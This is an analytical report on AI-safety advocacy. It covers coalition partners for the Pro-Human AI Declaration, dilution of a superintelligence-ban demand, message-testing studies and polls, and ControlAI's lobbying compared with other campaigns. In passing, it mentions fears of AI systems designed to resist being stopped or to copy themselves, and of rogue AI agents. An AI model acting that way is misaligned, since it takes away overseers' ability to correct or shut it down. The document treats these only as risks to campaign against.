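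Not signing the declaration also means different things for different groups. The ACLU and EPIC had staff in the room and still hadn't signed more than three months later, which is evidence of reluctance, or at least of slow internal approval. The event page lists nobody from an environmental campaign group, and the nearest thing to a large humanitarian organization was Plan International USA, represented by an undergraduate from its youth advisory board. Environmental and large humanitarian groups either weren't invited or didn't accept, so their absence is little evidence of how they would respond to a serious approach. Food & Water Watch didn't sign either, though it has gone further than almost any other established NGO in campaigning against superintelligence.

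### From signing to campaigning

FLI needs partners who will do more than sign, partly because American tax law bars it, as a charity, from campaigning for candidates. Nguyen points out that this limits what it can do in an election year. FLI launched its own advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million and a focus on five states. But advertising doesn't get a teachers' union to call its members or an online group to email millions of people.

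Ekō went from endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* to campaigning for it. It needed less persuading than most groups because it focused heavily on the long-term risks of AI, as its executive director, Emma Ruby-Sachs, said in New Orleans, where she put its membership at 23 million worldwide. Ekō says on its petition page that the people behind the declaration asked it to help make this "the largest public campaign on AI in history." It aims to collect a million names and send them to policymakers and company executives.

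*The Human Statement*, an Ekō page that signatories can pass on to friends as a personal invitation, showed 340,000 signatures by early September 2026. That equals about 1.5 per cent of Ekō's membership, although many signatories may not have been members before. It was only a third of the target, but far more than Ekō had contributed to FLI's previous effort, the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. When that statement had 71,390 signatures, just 5,000 of them came from an Ekō petition. The two totals don't measure support for the same thing. The 2025 statement was a short call for a prohibition, while people who sign *Stop the Race to Replace Humans*, one of Ekō's newer pages, are signing a paragraph about dignity, work and corporate accountability that doesn't mention a ban.

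Ekō also chose its own tone. FLI's preamble is about human dignity, family and faith, whereas Ekō's appeal for the *Pro Human Declaration* begins with the claim that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other "tech billionaires" are infiltrating the government. That probably works well on Ekō's usual audience and less well on a business-minded conservative who signed the same declaration. FLI had to accept this to reach people who had never heard of it.

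Ekō was not on the list of endorsing organizations in May, although Ruby-Sachs had signed personally. An advocate who judged commitment by that list alone would have overlooked the partner doing the most public work.

Other endorsers have campaigned on AI, but for their own priorities. Public Citizen and Demand Progress joined a drive to stop Congress from freezing state AI laws, which gathered more than 25,000 petitions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption*. The total was modest but well targeted, with over 3,000 petitions coming from the districts of the three House Democrats who lead their party's commission on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group and the third partner named in the drive, had two people in New Orleans but didn't endorse the declaration as an organization. State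 AI laws may well help a campaign on frontier AI, but the declaration probably doesn't deserve credit for this work, because both endorsers had good reasons to do it anyway.

The Future of Life Institute followed up with the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day gathering in Washington. The institute says the event built on the declaration and brought together more than 650 leaders and advocates, which is about seven times the attendance in New Orleans. It devoted its newsletter of 1 October 2026, titled "What do Bernie and Bannon agree on?", to the event. A gathering that large can show Congress how broad the alliance is and give a sympathetic policy officer an occasion to bring a sceptical boss, though it can't draft anything in a day. Whether it worked depends on what the attendees' organizations did afterwards, and attendance is as poor a guide to that as it was in January.

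### Recognizing nominal support

Outsiders can see some warning signs. Three executives of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, signed the declaration, as did the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, but neither group was on the list of organizations in May. A leader who signs without the organization either hasn't asked the board or has asked and been refused, and the advocate should find out which. Another sign is careless entries on the list, where one entry is "Self" and fourteen names appear twice.

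What a group tells its own members is more revealing. Richardson ended her article by asking readers of the G20 Interfaith Forum's blog to sign, which was a small but worthwhile effort. The Institute for Family Studies reposted the opening paragraphs of Nguyen's article on the day of publication, and one of its senior fellows supplied a quotation for the press release. That took perhaps an hour of staff time, which is a reasonable start for a think-tank but too little to count as a campaign.

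Reservations can be a good sign. Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology and democracy, added a note to its signature that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work, so someone there had evidently read all 33 principles. Its president, Tomicah Tillemann, later founded the separate Pro-Human AI Coalition with FLI's Anthony Aguirre and others, according to the coalition.

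The simplest way to test a group's support is to ask for something small that takes staff time. The advocate can ask who at the organization will handle the issue, when the group will email its members about it, and whether someone senior will come to one meeting with a lawmaker. If the group has done none of this after two or three months, it has lent only its name, and the advocate should plan the campaign without counting on its staff.

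## Keeping the demand intact among partners

A partner that puts its own staff on a campaign will want to write its own emails, so the advocate will no longer control every word. Some changes do far more damage than others. Suppose the demand is a ban on developing superintelligence. A partner might ask for compulsory safety tests instead, a weaker demand. It might keep the ban but list it among thirty other requests, so that a minister can grant a few easy ones and claim to have listened. Or it might ask for the same ban because of what AI could do to jobs, and never mention extinction.

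Partners dilute a campaign's goal when they weaken its demand or crowd it with other demands, but not when they give a different reason for the same demand, even if that annoys the people who started the campaign. Food & Water Watch took up superintelligence through its work on data centres, but it asks Congress for the same ban as Sanders and Casar. PauseAI also varies its reasons. One of its web pages begins with the lawyers, radiologists and translators whose work AI companies hope to automate, before describing job loss as "only the tip of the iceberg."

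### One demand in several texts

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked people to sign the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its only demand was a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably." The third principle of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published the following March, is nearly identical, except that the consensus need only be that development "can be done safely and controllably." This lowers the bar slightly, because scientists might agree that someone could build superintelligence safely long before they agree that the company about to try will do so.

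The crowding is more obvious, because the ban is now one of 33 principles. On a strict reading, six of the 33 (18 per cent) deal with loss of control. They cover human control in general, the power to override AI systems, the ban, an off-switch, a rule against designs that resist shutdown or copy themselves, and independent review of highly autonomous systems. A looser reading could include the principle against irreversibly limiting humanity's future, which would raise the share to 21 per cent. Most of the others are about monopolies, children, personal data, labelling and legal liability.

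Counting clauses slightly overstates the dilution. The six principles all come in the first section, and the rule on design also forbids systems that can "autonomously self-improve," with no condition for lifting the ban. A government that adopted that rule might restrain AI companies sooner than one that adopted only the 2025 statement.

FLI has not always drawn attention to the ban, though. In the launch press release, Hardin highlighted three other principles: no legal personhood for AI, labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for executives in certain cases. FLI's polling may explain the choice. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69 per cent of likely voters agreed with the ban and only 9 per cent disagreed, but every other individual principle with a published figure had more support, including 85 per cent for the power to override AI systems.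 A press officer with those results would be unlikely to lead with the ban, so it can lose prominence even if no union or church asks for that.

Ekō is collecting signatures for the declaration and has shortened it further, in different ways on different pages. On *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026), signers back the five section headings, beginning with "Keep Humans in Charge," and must follow a link to find the ban. Another Ekō page prints the ban in full, but the paragraph people sign, further down the page, is about dignity, work and accountable companies and doesn't mention superintelligence.

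The oddest version is the Stop the Race to Replace Humans page headed "Say NO to Reckless AI." It argues mostly about loss of control and warns that companies are building powerful systems "explicitly designed to resist being stopped." It then offers the same paragraph about dignity and work, and leaves out the demand for a ban even though its argument supports one.

This limits what anyone can claim about the signatures. When Ekō's counter stood at 340,000, a campaigner could fairly have told a minister that a great many people wanted humans to stay in charge of AI. If the campaigner had said that they had all asked for a ban on superintelligence, an opponent could have disproved the claim by opening the petition. Ekō can ask its members to support a ban, as it did in 2025 with the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

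Once a text is public, people who never signed it can rewrite it too. A Malaysian consumer organization combined most of the declaration's preamble with an essay by the campaigner Bert Wander and published the result as *AI Should Serve Humanity, NOT Replace or Endanger It*. In it, the organization calls for drug-style approval for AI products, computing power reserved for public purposes, new taxes to replace those that workers now pay, and a kill switch. The text still includes loss of control among its concerns but omits the ban. FLI could hardly have prevented this and may welcome the readers, but it shouldn't count the organization as a supporter of the ban.

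### Leicht's argument against a movement

In his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the researcher Anton Leicht argued that safety advocates who seek mass support should expect to lose their demand. Useful policy depends on how companies build dangerous systems, which keeps changing. Leicht's examples are a pause at the level of GPT-4 (OpenAI's 2023 model) and a legal threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (a measure of the computing used in training). A movement that had formed around either would now be defending something unworkable. A small group of experts can drop such a demand quickly, but a movement can't, because its members measure success by the goal they joined to win, and changing it can feel like betrayal.

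Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because anyone could check whether fewer people were dying. Campaigners on frontier AI can't check their progress this way, because a fall in the risk of extinction isn't visible. Some apparent victories might even make things worse, for example if a company kept its most advanced model for internal use instead of releasing it.

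Leicht doubts that arguments about loss of control can attract enough people to form a movement, so organizers would have to recruit allies who are angry about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology in general. Those causes are easier to campaign on, and they take over when the safety experts can't say what to ask for next. The movement then becomes an "everything bagel of populist commitments," and politicians can satisfy supporters who want AI regulation with a law that barely touches the most advanced systems.

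Leicht's point about changing policy is strong against technical thresholds but weaker against a ban. The essay contrasts the campaign to leave the European Union, which united a very mixed crowd behind a single policy, with AI safety, which had no comparably ambitious goal. FLI published its superintelligence statement the next month, and a year later lawmakers in Washington and London had introduced bills for a ban. A ban on an outcome doesn't become outdated when companies change how they train models, although its definition may. If a bill's wording covers systems that millions of people already use, campaigners will have to narrow it or explain why those people should stop using them, and some supporters will see either as a betrayal.

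Specialists, as well as broad allies, have rival proposals. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers think that people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but can't prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Their demand for a delay to a fixed date differs from the permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill.

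Social Change Lab starts from the same uncertainty as Leicht but draws the opposite conclusion. In a report quoted by Transformer, the group's researchers suggested that social movements may suit AI particularly well because AI development is "fast, unpredictable, wide-ranging," and a movement can press several concerns at once. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, thinks many technical and policy people underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects. That is a fair answer to Leicht's low expectations of a movement's supporters, but it does less to address the worry about betrayal, since people who understand a demand may still leave when it changes.

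PauseAI US takes a more practical approach, requiring members only to accept its solutions, whatever their reasons. Someone who worries about water use can join, but the group doesn't have to add water to its list of demands. The rule protects well against crowding by other demands, but it doesn't make the pause easier to revise and may make it harder, because a pause is the only thing the members have agreed on. Felix De Simone, the group's organizing director, seems more worried about partisanship. He told Transformer that AI must avoid "at all costs" the fate of climate change, which became a party issue in the United States.

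Leicht would prefer a mix of narrow organizations that each speak for one constituency, such as Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. These groups can support campaigns case by case without being held to a common text. But narrow groups also sign broad texts, as Encode did when it endorsed the declaration.

### Leading with present harms or with extinction

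Letting partners give their own reasons is easier to accept if those reasons work better. The most direct American evidence comes from *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which endorsed the declaration. The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling, judged by whether the message would make them do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

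Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle but did better among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last overall, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six.

A forced choice like this only ranks messages against one another. It can show that people found other messages more compelling than those about extinction, but it can't show that the extinction messages failed to move them. Nobody in the test had to sign or write anything. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and the researchers say more testing is needed. Jobs were the winning theme, but people in focus groups who cared a lot about jobs rarely connected their own job with politics, and many thought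 it was up to them to retrain. A frightening message about employment may therefore mostly lead people to retrain rather than campaign.

A Seismic survey from June 2025 covered about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Sixty per cent worried about its effect on relationships and 57 per cent about jobs, while 69 per cent of parents worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. But respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as an issue. An established NGO that already campaigns on one of those issues can therefore raise AI with members who would ignore a message about AI alone.

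The survey also offers a hint about whom to approach. The researchers divided respondents into twenty groups and singled out one they call World Guardians. These people are fairly affluent, a little older and socially progressive, and they sign petitions and worry about the climate. They sound very like the members of an environmental charity, and sixty per cent of them think there is too little regulation of AI.

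Social Change Lab has since run a randomized trial in Britain, published in March 2026, in which 3,467 adults read about different AI harms. On an index of willingness to act that set environmental harm at 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which makes this stronger evidence than a ranking of slogans. Extinction mobilized people least in both the British and American studies, but the results for jobs differed, so a union shouldn't assume that a message from one country will work in the other.

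Campaigners who talk about extinction do not necessarily harm their partners' causes. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. This might reassure a rights group that fears distraction from those harms.

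The bigger problem with present harms is that they point to remedies other than a ban. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger over chatbots and suicide could produce compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, and that governments could later use the same measures against catastrophic risks. They admit that reform might stop at age limits for chatbots, and even their full list of measures doesn't include a ban. A teenager's death is a good reason to make chatbots safer, and a parent who joined a campaign because of one may be content when companies do that. Avaaz's petition *Towards a Better and Safer AI* tells the story of 16-year-old Adam Raine, whose parents say ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide, and then calls for the public to have a voice in the future of AI, which is a reasonable demand but far short of prohibition.

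A partner's different reason for backing a demand doesn't itself dilute the demand, but it can lead to dilution. Before agreeing to such a reason, an advocate should ask what else would satisfy a partner who holds it. Retraining schemes might satisfy a partner worried about jobs. Fewer alternatives would satisfy a partner who accepts Food & Water Watch's argument that the people building superintelligence have already shown they can't be trusted. An advocate demanding independent testing has much less to worry about, because nearly all the popular reasons support that demand.

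### The polls of autumn 2026

All these studies came before the public alarm about AI in the autumn of 2026. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, polls from 2025 typically found around 60 per cent of people concerned about losing control of AI. In mid-September 2026, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), published within days of it, reported a similar majority in a Politico poll, quite possibly the same one. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, found 73 per cent of Americans concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38 per cent who were very concerned.

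The questions differ too much to measure the rise exactly, but by late 2026 most Americans already worry about extinction from AI, so an established NGO's board has less reason to fear that its members will find the subject eccentric. These polls measured worry, whereas the earlier studies examined what moves people to act, so it remains unclear whether members would now act on it. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing it. Partners who talk about misuse by companies, governments or criminals will probably still find a larger audience than those who talk about AI escaping control.

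Support for the demand depends heavily on the options a pollster offers. When FLI asked about a conditional ban on superintelligence, 69 per cent supported it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October study by the firm Bryson Gillette, which found that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But when Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 30 per cent wanted to stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent said AI was moving too fast, a view compatible with either slowing or stopping development (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

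Part of the gap arises because "powerful AI systems" include far more than superintelligence. The rest probably comes from offering a middle option, since someone who would choose a ban over nothing may well prefer a slowdown to both. Partners' boards are likely to behave the same way, so an advocate who invites them to suggest alternatives to a ban can expect them to propose a slowdown.

### Safeguards and their cost

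The simplest protection is to fix the core demand in one sentence before approaching partners, and to tell them that everything else is negotiable. Given Leicht's warning, the sentence should state the outcome and leave technical thresholds to an annex that a few experts can update. The advocate will lose every group that wants only something close to the demand, such as a consumer federation that would support legal liability but not a ban. The advocate may also lose some of the groups that signed the declaration. The American Federation of Teachers, for example, signed a text that also suited its own policy on AI in schools, so its signature doesn't show whether it would have signed a call for a ban alone.

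An advocate can also ask for the right to approve wording. A partner is most likely to agree if this covers only the sentence that people sign and any description of the demand, leaving the partner to choose its reasons, its tone and whom to blame. Ekō could have kept its attack on tech billionaires and added one line about superintelligence to the paragraph above the signature box. It also helps to let the partner publish if it hears nothing within two working days. Even so, some large NGOs won't let outsiders approve anything they send to their own members, and online campaigners who test several versions of a page in a morning will resent the delay. If an advocate can insist on only one safeguard, it should be approval of wording, since the signed sentence determines what the campaign can later claim.

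Separate statements for separate aims would deal with crowding. FLI could have published separate short texts on children, liability and superintelligence, and let groups choose which to sign. Fewer groups would have signed the superintelligence text, but each signature would have been stronger evidence of support for its demand. FLI would also have lost the declaration's main attraction, which was that unions, churches and political opponents had all signed the same text. A less drastic compromise is a single document with a box to tick beside each section or principle. The note that Project Liberty Institute added to its signature suggests that at least some organizations will specify their reservations if given the chance. The drawback for the advocate is that everyone, including the AI companies, could count how many partners had not ticked the box for the ban.

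Exit terms matter most when a government offers less than the campaign wants. If Andy Burnham put his four guardrails into British law without a ban, a child-safety group might reasonably call that a victory and stop campaigning, while the campaign's founders would want to carry on. Partners can agree in advance that none of them may accept an offer on behalf of the others, that any of them can leave at, say, thirty days' notice, and that the campaign will remove a departing partner's name from everything. A cautious board may be more willing to join if it knows how it can leave. But some potential partners will take the discussion as a sign of distrust, and easy exits let members leave just when the campaign needs them to hold out for more.

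The terms should also settle who keeps the supporters' contact details. Ekō's petition pages tell signers that Ekō will keep them updated about this and similar campaigns, so Ekō can write to them afterwards. Unless FLI has arranged to share the list, it would have to rely on its own newsletter of about 70,000 subscribers.

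## Building a dedicated organization

The founder of a new group writes the demand, hires the staff and owns the mailing list, so they don't have to negotiate each of these safeguards with every partner, as an advocate working through established NGOs does. But the founder has to decide things that an established NGO settled decades ago: how many things to ask for, whether to lobby or recruit members, how much to rely on volunteers, and where the money will come from. ControlAI, PauseAI and the Center for AI Policy, an American group that closed in 2025, made quite different choices.

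### One demand or several

Between October 2023 and the middle of 2024, ControlAI ran three campaigns in quick succession, one of them against deepfakes. Since the end of 2024 it has campaigned only on extinction and how to prevent it. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, a fundraising plan in which ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour say they are still proud of the deepfake campaign. But they count it as a failure if staff spend time promoting other topics, such as job losses, AI ethics or autonomous weapons.

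Miotti and colleagues are thinking about the late stages of a campaign, when officials will look for a half-measure because a ban would force governments to slow down general-purpose AI and give up economic and military advantages. They expect people who vaguely dislike AI to accept one, and only people who understand the risk of extinction to hold out. They cite the environmental movement as a warning, because in their view it welcomed anyone with good feelings about the environment and ended up opposing nuclear power. The example is awkward for their argument because Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, backed by a coalition of more than 100 NGOs, won Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, the first binding national climate law in the world. Those NGOs had many other causes, but they united behind one clear request.

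A group that talks only about extinction also loses some of its public audience, given how badly the theme did in the message tests. This matters less for ControlAI than for most groups because its staff spend much of their time meeting lawmakers individually. García Martínez, who gave the British briefings, recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first MPs and staffers to see her campaign statement told her nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She kept the word, and by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. She now asks how many people have given the same advice, and wants far more evidence before changing a core message than a minor one. This is a good rule for founders, though a stubborn founder could use it to ignore sound advice for years.

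### How ControlAI lobbies

ControlAI calls its method the Direct Institutional Plan. The group designs specific policies, explains the danger to everyone with a role in the democratic process, and asks each of them to take a public position. In Britain, the group has mostly repeated one sequence of steps.

ControlAI's approach begins with a briefing. The group had no contacts in Parliament and had to approach lawmakers cold. García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. She had expected party to matter a great deal, but found that a lawmaker's background, such as training in computer science or an interest in environmental problems, affected the conversation more.

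Campaigners then ask the lawmakers to publicly support a short statement. It cites scientists' and company heads' warnings about extinction, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and urges the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". About half of the lawmakers briefed agree to support it.

Supporters then help to recruit others. The first ten were by far the hardest for García Martínez to recruit, because nobody else had yet taken the risk. The number then rose steadily to about 40 or 50 as she gave more briefings. After that, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, and meetings became easier to get. Constituents also used ControlAI's online tool to write to their MPs, which made the subject harder for MPs to ignore.

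The last step is to give supporters something to do. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to complain, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now suggests actions early. By January 2026 supporters had written articles, questioned ministers and raised superintelligence in two House of Lords debates, one of them about an international moratorium. In March, Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, according to an assessment of ControlAI that lgonza co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about doing the most good with limited resources. The amendment wouldn't ban anything, which presumably made it easier to support. Six months later Sobel introduced the bill that would impose a ban.

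Miotti and colleagues compare all this to a sales funnel, in which a company counts how many customers get from each stage to the next. They started by counting supporters. Later they also counted individual lawmakers' public declarations that followed a ControlAI briefing and mentioned extinction or preventing superintelligence. That count had reached 21 in Britain by the spring of 2026. They argue that with numbers this clear, even a new graduate can be told to raise one, so the group doesn't depend on a few exceptionally gifted people.

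They cite Canada as their best evidence. ControlAI's only staff member there, who had never worked in policy before, describes the work under the pen name Ishual (2026) in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* Between July 2025 and November 2026, Ishual briefed more than 135 of Canada's roughly 430 federal lawmakers for at least half an hour each. This shows that a lobbyist can manage without insider connections. It is weaker evidence that anyone could do the job, because Ishual had been a senior safety scientist in the research group of Yoshua Bengio, one of the most famous AI researchers.

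### Access, endorsement and law

ControlAI's access to lawmakers has grown fast. Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), reported that the group had briefed more than 200 parliamentarians by January 2026 and 279 by March. He credits a team of fewer than 15 people and describes the budget only as small compared with the scale of the problem. By August, ControlAI was reporting a total of more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States.

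Most of the British lawmakers are backbenchers, who can't commit the government to anything. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza's assessment counts at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one between a minister and ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI policy, the industry had 314 meetings and ControlAI had none. lgonza acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like, because ControlAI was concentrating on Parliament. The group has also briefed the Prime Minister's office. Still, ministers decide which bills get parliamentary time, and they were hearing almost entirely from the industry and its allies.

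ControlAI passed 100 British endorsements in December 2025 and had 125 on 5 May 2026. Its website still listed "over 125" in August. The group gained about seven or eight supporters a month in its first year or so and about five a month in early 2026. It was therefore adding supporters more slowly, although García Martínez wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster". The easiest people to persuade had perhaps already signed, and by then the staff were also busy with debates and amendments.

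The statement's wording also limits what ControlAI can claim. It mentions extinction but doesn't call for a ban, and a Labour MP who signed it was only asking a Labour government to keep a promise. García Martínez says this was deliberate, because she could talk to parliamentarians about prohibition once they understood the problem. But a minister could fully satisfy the statement with rules that let companies build superintelligence under licence.

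The letter of 11 September 2026, in which more than 70 MPs and peers backed Sobel's bill, is therefore better evidence of support for a ban. It also asked Andy Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement through "a coalition of the willing". The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others. They included Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, as Stan (2026) reports in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*. In May, ControlAI had 93 supporters at Westminster. If everyone who signed the letter came from that group, about three-quarters of the group went from asking for regulation to asking for a ban, which would be a very good result. In Canada, where the campaign is for a prohibition,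 Ishual reports just over 40 public supporters, about 30 per cent of the lawmakers briefed. That is well below the British rate, perhaps because the request is stronger, though the Canadian statement only became public in June.

None of this has become law, and the government has refused to back the bill. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech proposing a law but doesn't provide time to pass it. The House scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, though that doesn't guarantee a debate. Out-Law notes that private members' bills very rarely become law because they lack time and government support.

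The government may still reconsider its refusal. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. Undecided ministers can still be persuaded, but they may offer something much narrower than a ban. García Martínez advises campaigners to work out in advance which parts of a policy are essential and which they could trade away. In the case of Sobel's bill, it seems Burnham could accept the duty to seek an international agreement, given his plans for the G20, but ControlAI exists to win the ban itself.

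### How ControlAI compares with other campaigns

The Effective Altruism Forum assessment compares ControlAI's recruitment of parliamentarians with eight other British campaigns. It isn't independent, because both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which works with ControlAI, and because they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose all of this and invite criticism. They conclude that ControlAI is at or near the top for speed, and that it had fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign.

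Six of the other campaigns recruited national lawmakers. Dividing the assessment's totals by the years and the staff involved gives the rates below.

| Campaign | Lawmakers recruited | Per year | Parliamentary staff | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 in 16 months | 94 | About 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 in 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 in 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
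| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 in 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 in 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2, informal | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak, over 15 years | 9 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (anti-poverty) | 375 in 40 years | 9 | 6–8 | 1–2 |

The other two campaigns are hard to compare because the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months through an online form, and Greenpeace collected pledges from voters.

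ControlAI does well on these figures, but Zero Hour may have done as well or better per member of staff, depending on whether one person or two did its parliamentary work. The assessment also counts from December 2024, although García Martínez began briefing that September. Including the four extra months would cut ControlAI's rate to 75 a year.

The mix of lawmakers makes a bigger difference. Only about 47 of ControlAI's 125 supporters were MPs, and the rest sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI therefore recruited about 35 MPs a year, the same as Zero Hour, while the People's Pledge recruited 87 in its first year. Supporters in the Lords can start a debate, but a campaign that wants a law needs votes in the Commons.

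The adjustment for starting advantages rightly helps ControlAI considerably. When it began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US Representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had already declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge had a wealthy Labour donor as chairman, a sympathetic press and a poll showing 61 per cent support for a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. But the adjustment depends on the assessment's judgements of how novel each campaign's issue was and how demanding its request was. The assessment rates ControlAI's request "high", the same as Zero Hour's request to back a specific bill. "Moderate" seems fairer for a statement that reminds the government of its own promise.

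The assessment's percentages also slightly overstate ControlAI's support. It puts the group's 125 supporters at about 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians, which implies a total of roughly 1,400, about the size of the two houses at Westminster. But 32 of the 125 sit in the other legislatures, and without them the share falls to 6.6 per cent.

Its final claim, that more money for ControlAI would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction, goes well beyond this evidence. The comparison covers staff numbers, not spending. It also covers only the collection of endorsements, and a campaign has much more to do than that. The Big Ask needed far more staff than ControlAI to collect a fairly weak form of endorsement, but its bill was in the government's programme 18 months after launch and became law two years after that. Campaigns can also lose support they have won. The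 Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election, which is a good argument for ControlAI's practice of recruiting in every party.

### Members and volunteers

The main argument for recruiting members is that a lobbying group without them can win over a lawmaker and still have nothing to offer, or threaten, at the next election. Some critics of ControlAI go further and argue that warning the powerful is itself dangerous, because early warnings about AI helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. They say politicians who hear how powerful superintelligence might be could likewise decide to build it first, and only a movement with its own base could stop them. Miotti and colleagues are less worried, because they think governments rarely take bold positions on their own and mostly respond to prevailing opinion. Miotti "completely" agrees, in comments on the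 LessWrong forum, that success will take a strong public movement.

ControlAI hasn't really built an organization of its supporters yet. In the spring of 2026 it had 180,000 email subscribers. About 30,000 supporters had contacted a lawmaker, around 2,000 were willing to spend five minutes a week on small tasks, and dozens had attended trial events in person. When ControlAI emails its list asking people to write or call, about 2 per cent do. ControlAI can call on these people, but they don't choose its leaders or its demand. Miotti and colleagues admit that they lack the staff to organize them properly.

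PauseAI has relied on volunteers from the start, and the leaders of its national groups know their own politicians and can adapt the message. By late 2025 PauseAI US had more than 15 local groups. Because it uses volunteers, PauseAI can start a branch in a new city much more easily than ControlAI, which has to raise money for a salary first. But the central organization can't supervise everything local volunteers do, so it depends on rules, such as the ban on illegal action, and on the character of each group's leaders.

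Protests are PauseAI's most visible activity. A march such as the one in London on 28 February 2026 gives volunteers a date to work towards and something to invite their friends to, but it is less useful once it is over. Between protests, PauseAI US's local groups hold public information sessions, run workshops where people learn to contact their elected officials, and meet politicians in their home districts. By late 2025 the organization had held more than 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers. Building a membership can therefore also add to an organization's capacity to lobby. A volunteer who votes in the district can get a hearing that a professional from London or Washington might not.

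Volunteers are less persistent. García Martínez held follow-up meetings, answered difficult questions and revised her explanations over 18 months, which is a lot to ask of somebody with another job. The British figures in lgonza's assessment allow a rough comparison. ControlAI's subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to lawmakers, and the assessment attributes five to ten signatures to the emails alone, or at best one per thousand emails. Briefings produced a signature about half the time. However, the emails required few resources from ControlAI, and some probably helped to secure the briefings. If a group can afford only two or three staff, it makes sense to pay someone to meet lawmakers and someone to look after volunteers, who tend to leave when nobody answers their messages.

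### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

Like ControlAI, the Center for AI Policy was a lobbying group with paid staff, and it was just as busy. In about two years in Washington, its staff had more than 400 meetings with congressional aides and held eight briefings on Capitol Hill. They also organized a demonstration day where AI safety researchers showed the technology's dangers to guests, including Representative Bill Foster, who later went to other AI safety events.

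Unlike ControlAI, the group had several demands. It drafted an ambitious licensing system for the most powerful AI, with independent auditors and emergency powers for the government. Congress was unlikely to pass that, so the group also drafted smaller bills to protect whistleblowers, improve cybersecurity and make the government plan for more advanced AI. Its briefings even covered education and music. Congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills three times, in one case giving a safety office more power. It also endorsed about a dozen bills that others had written.

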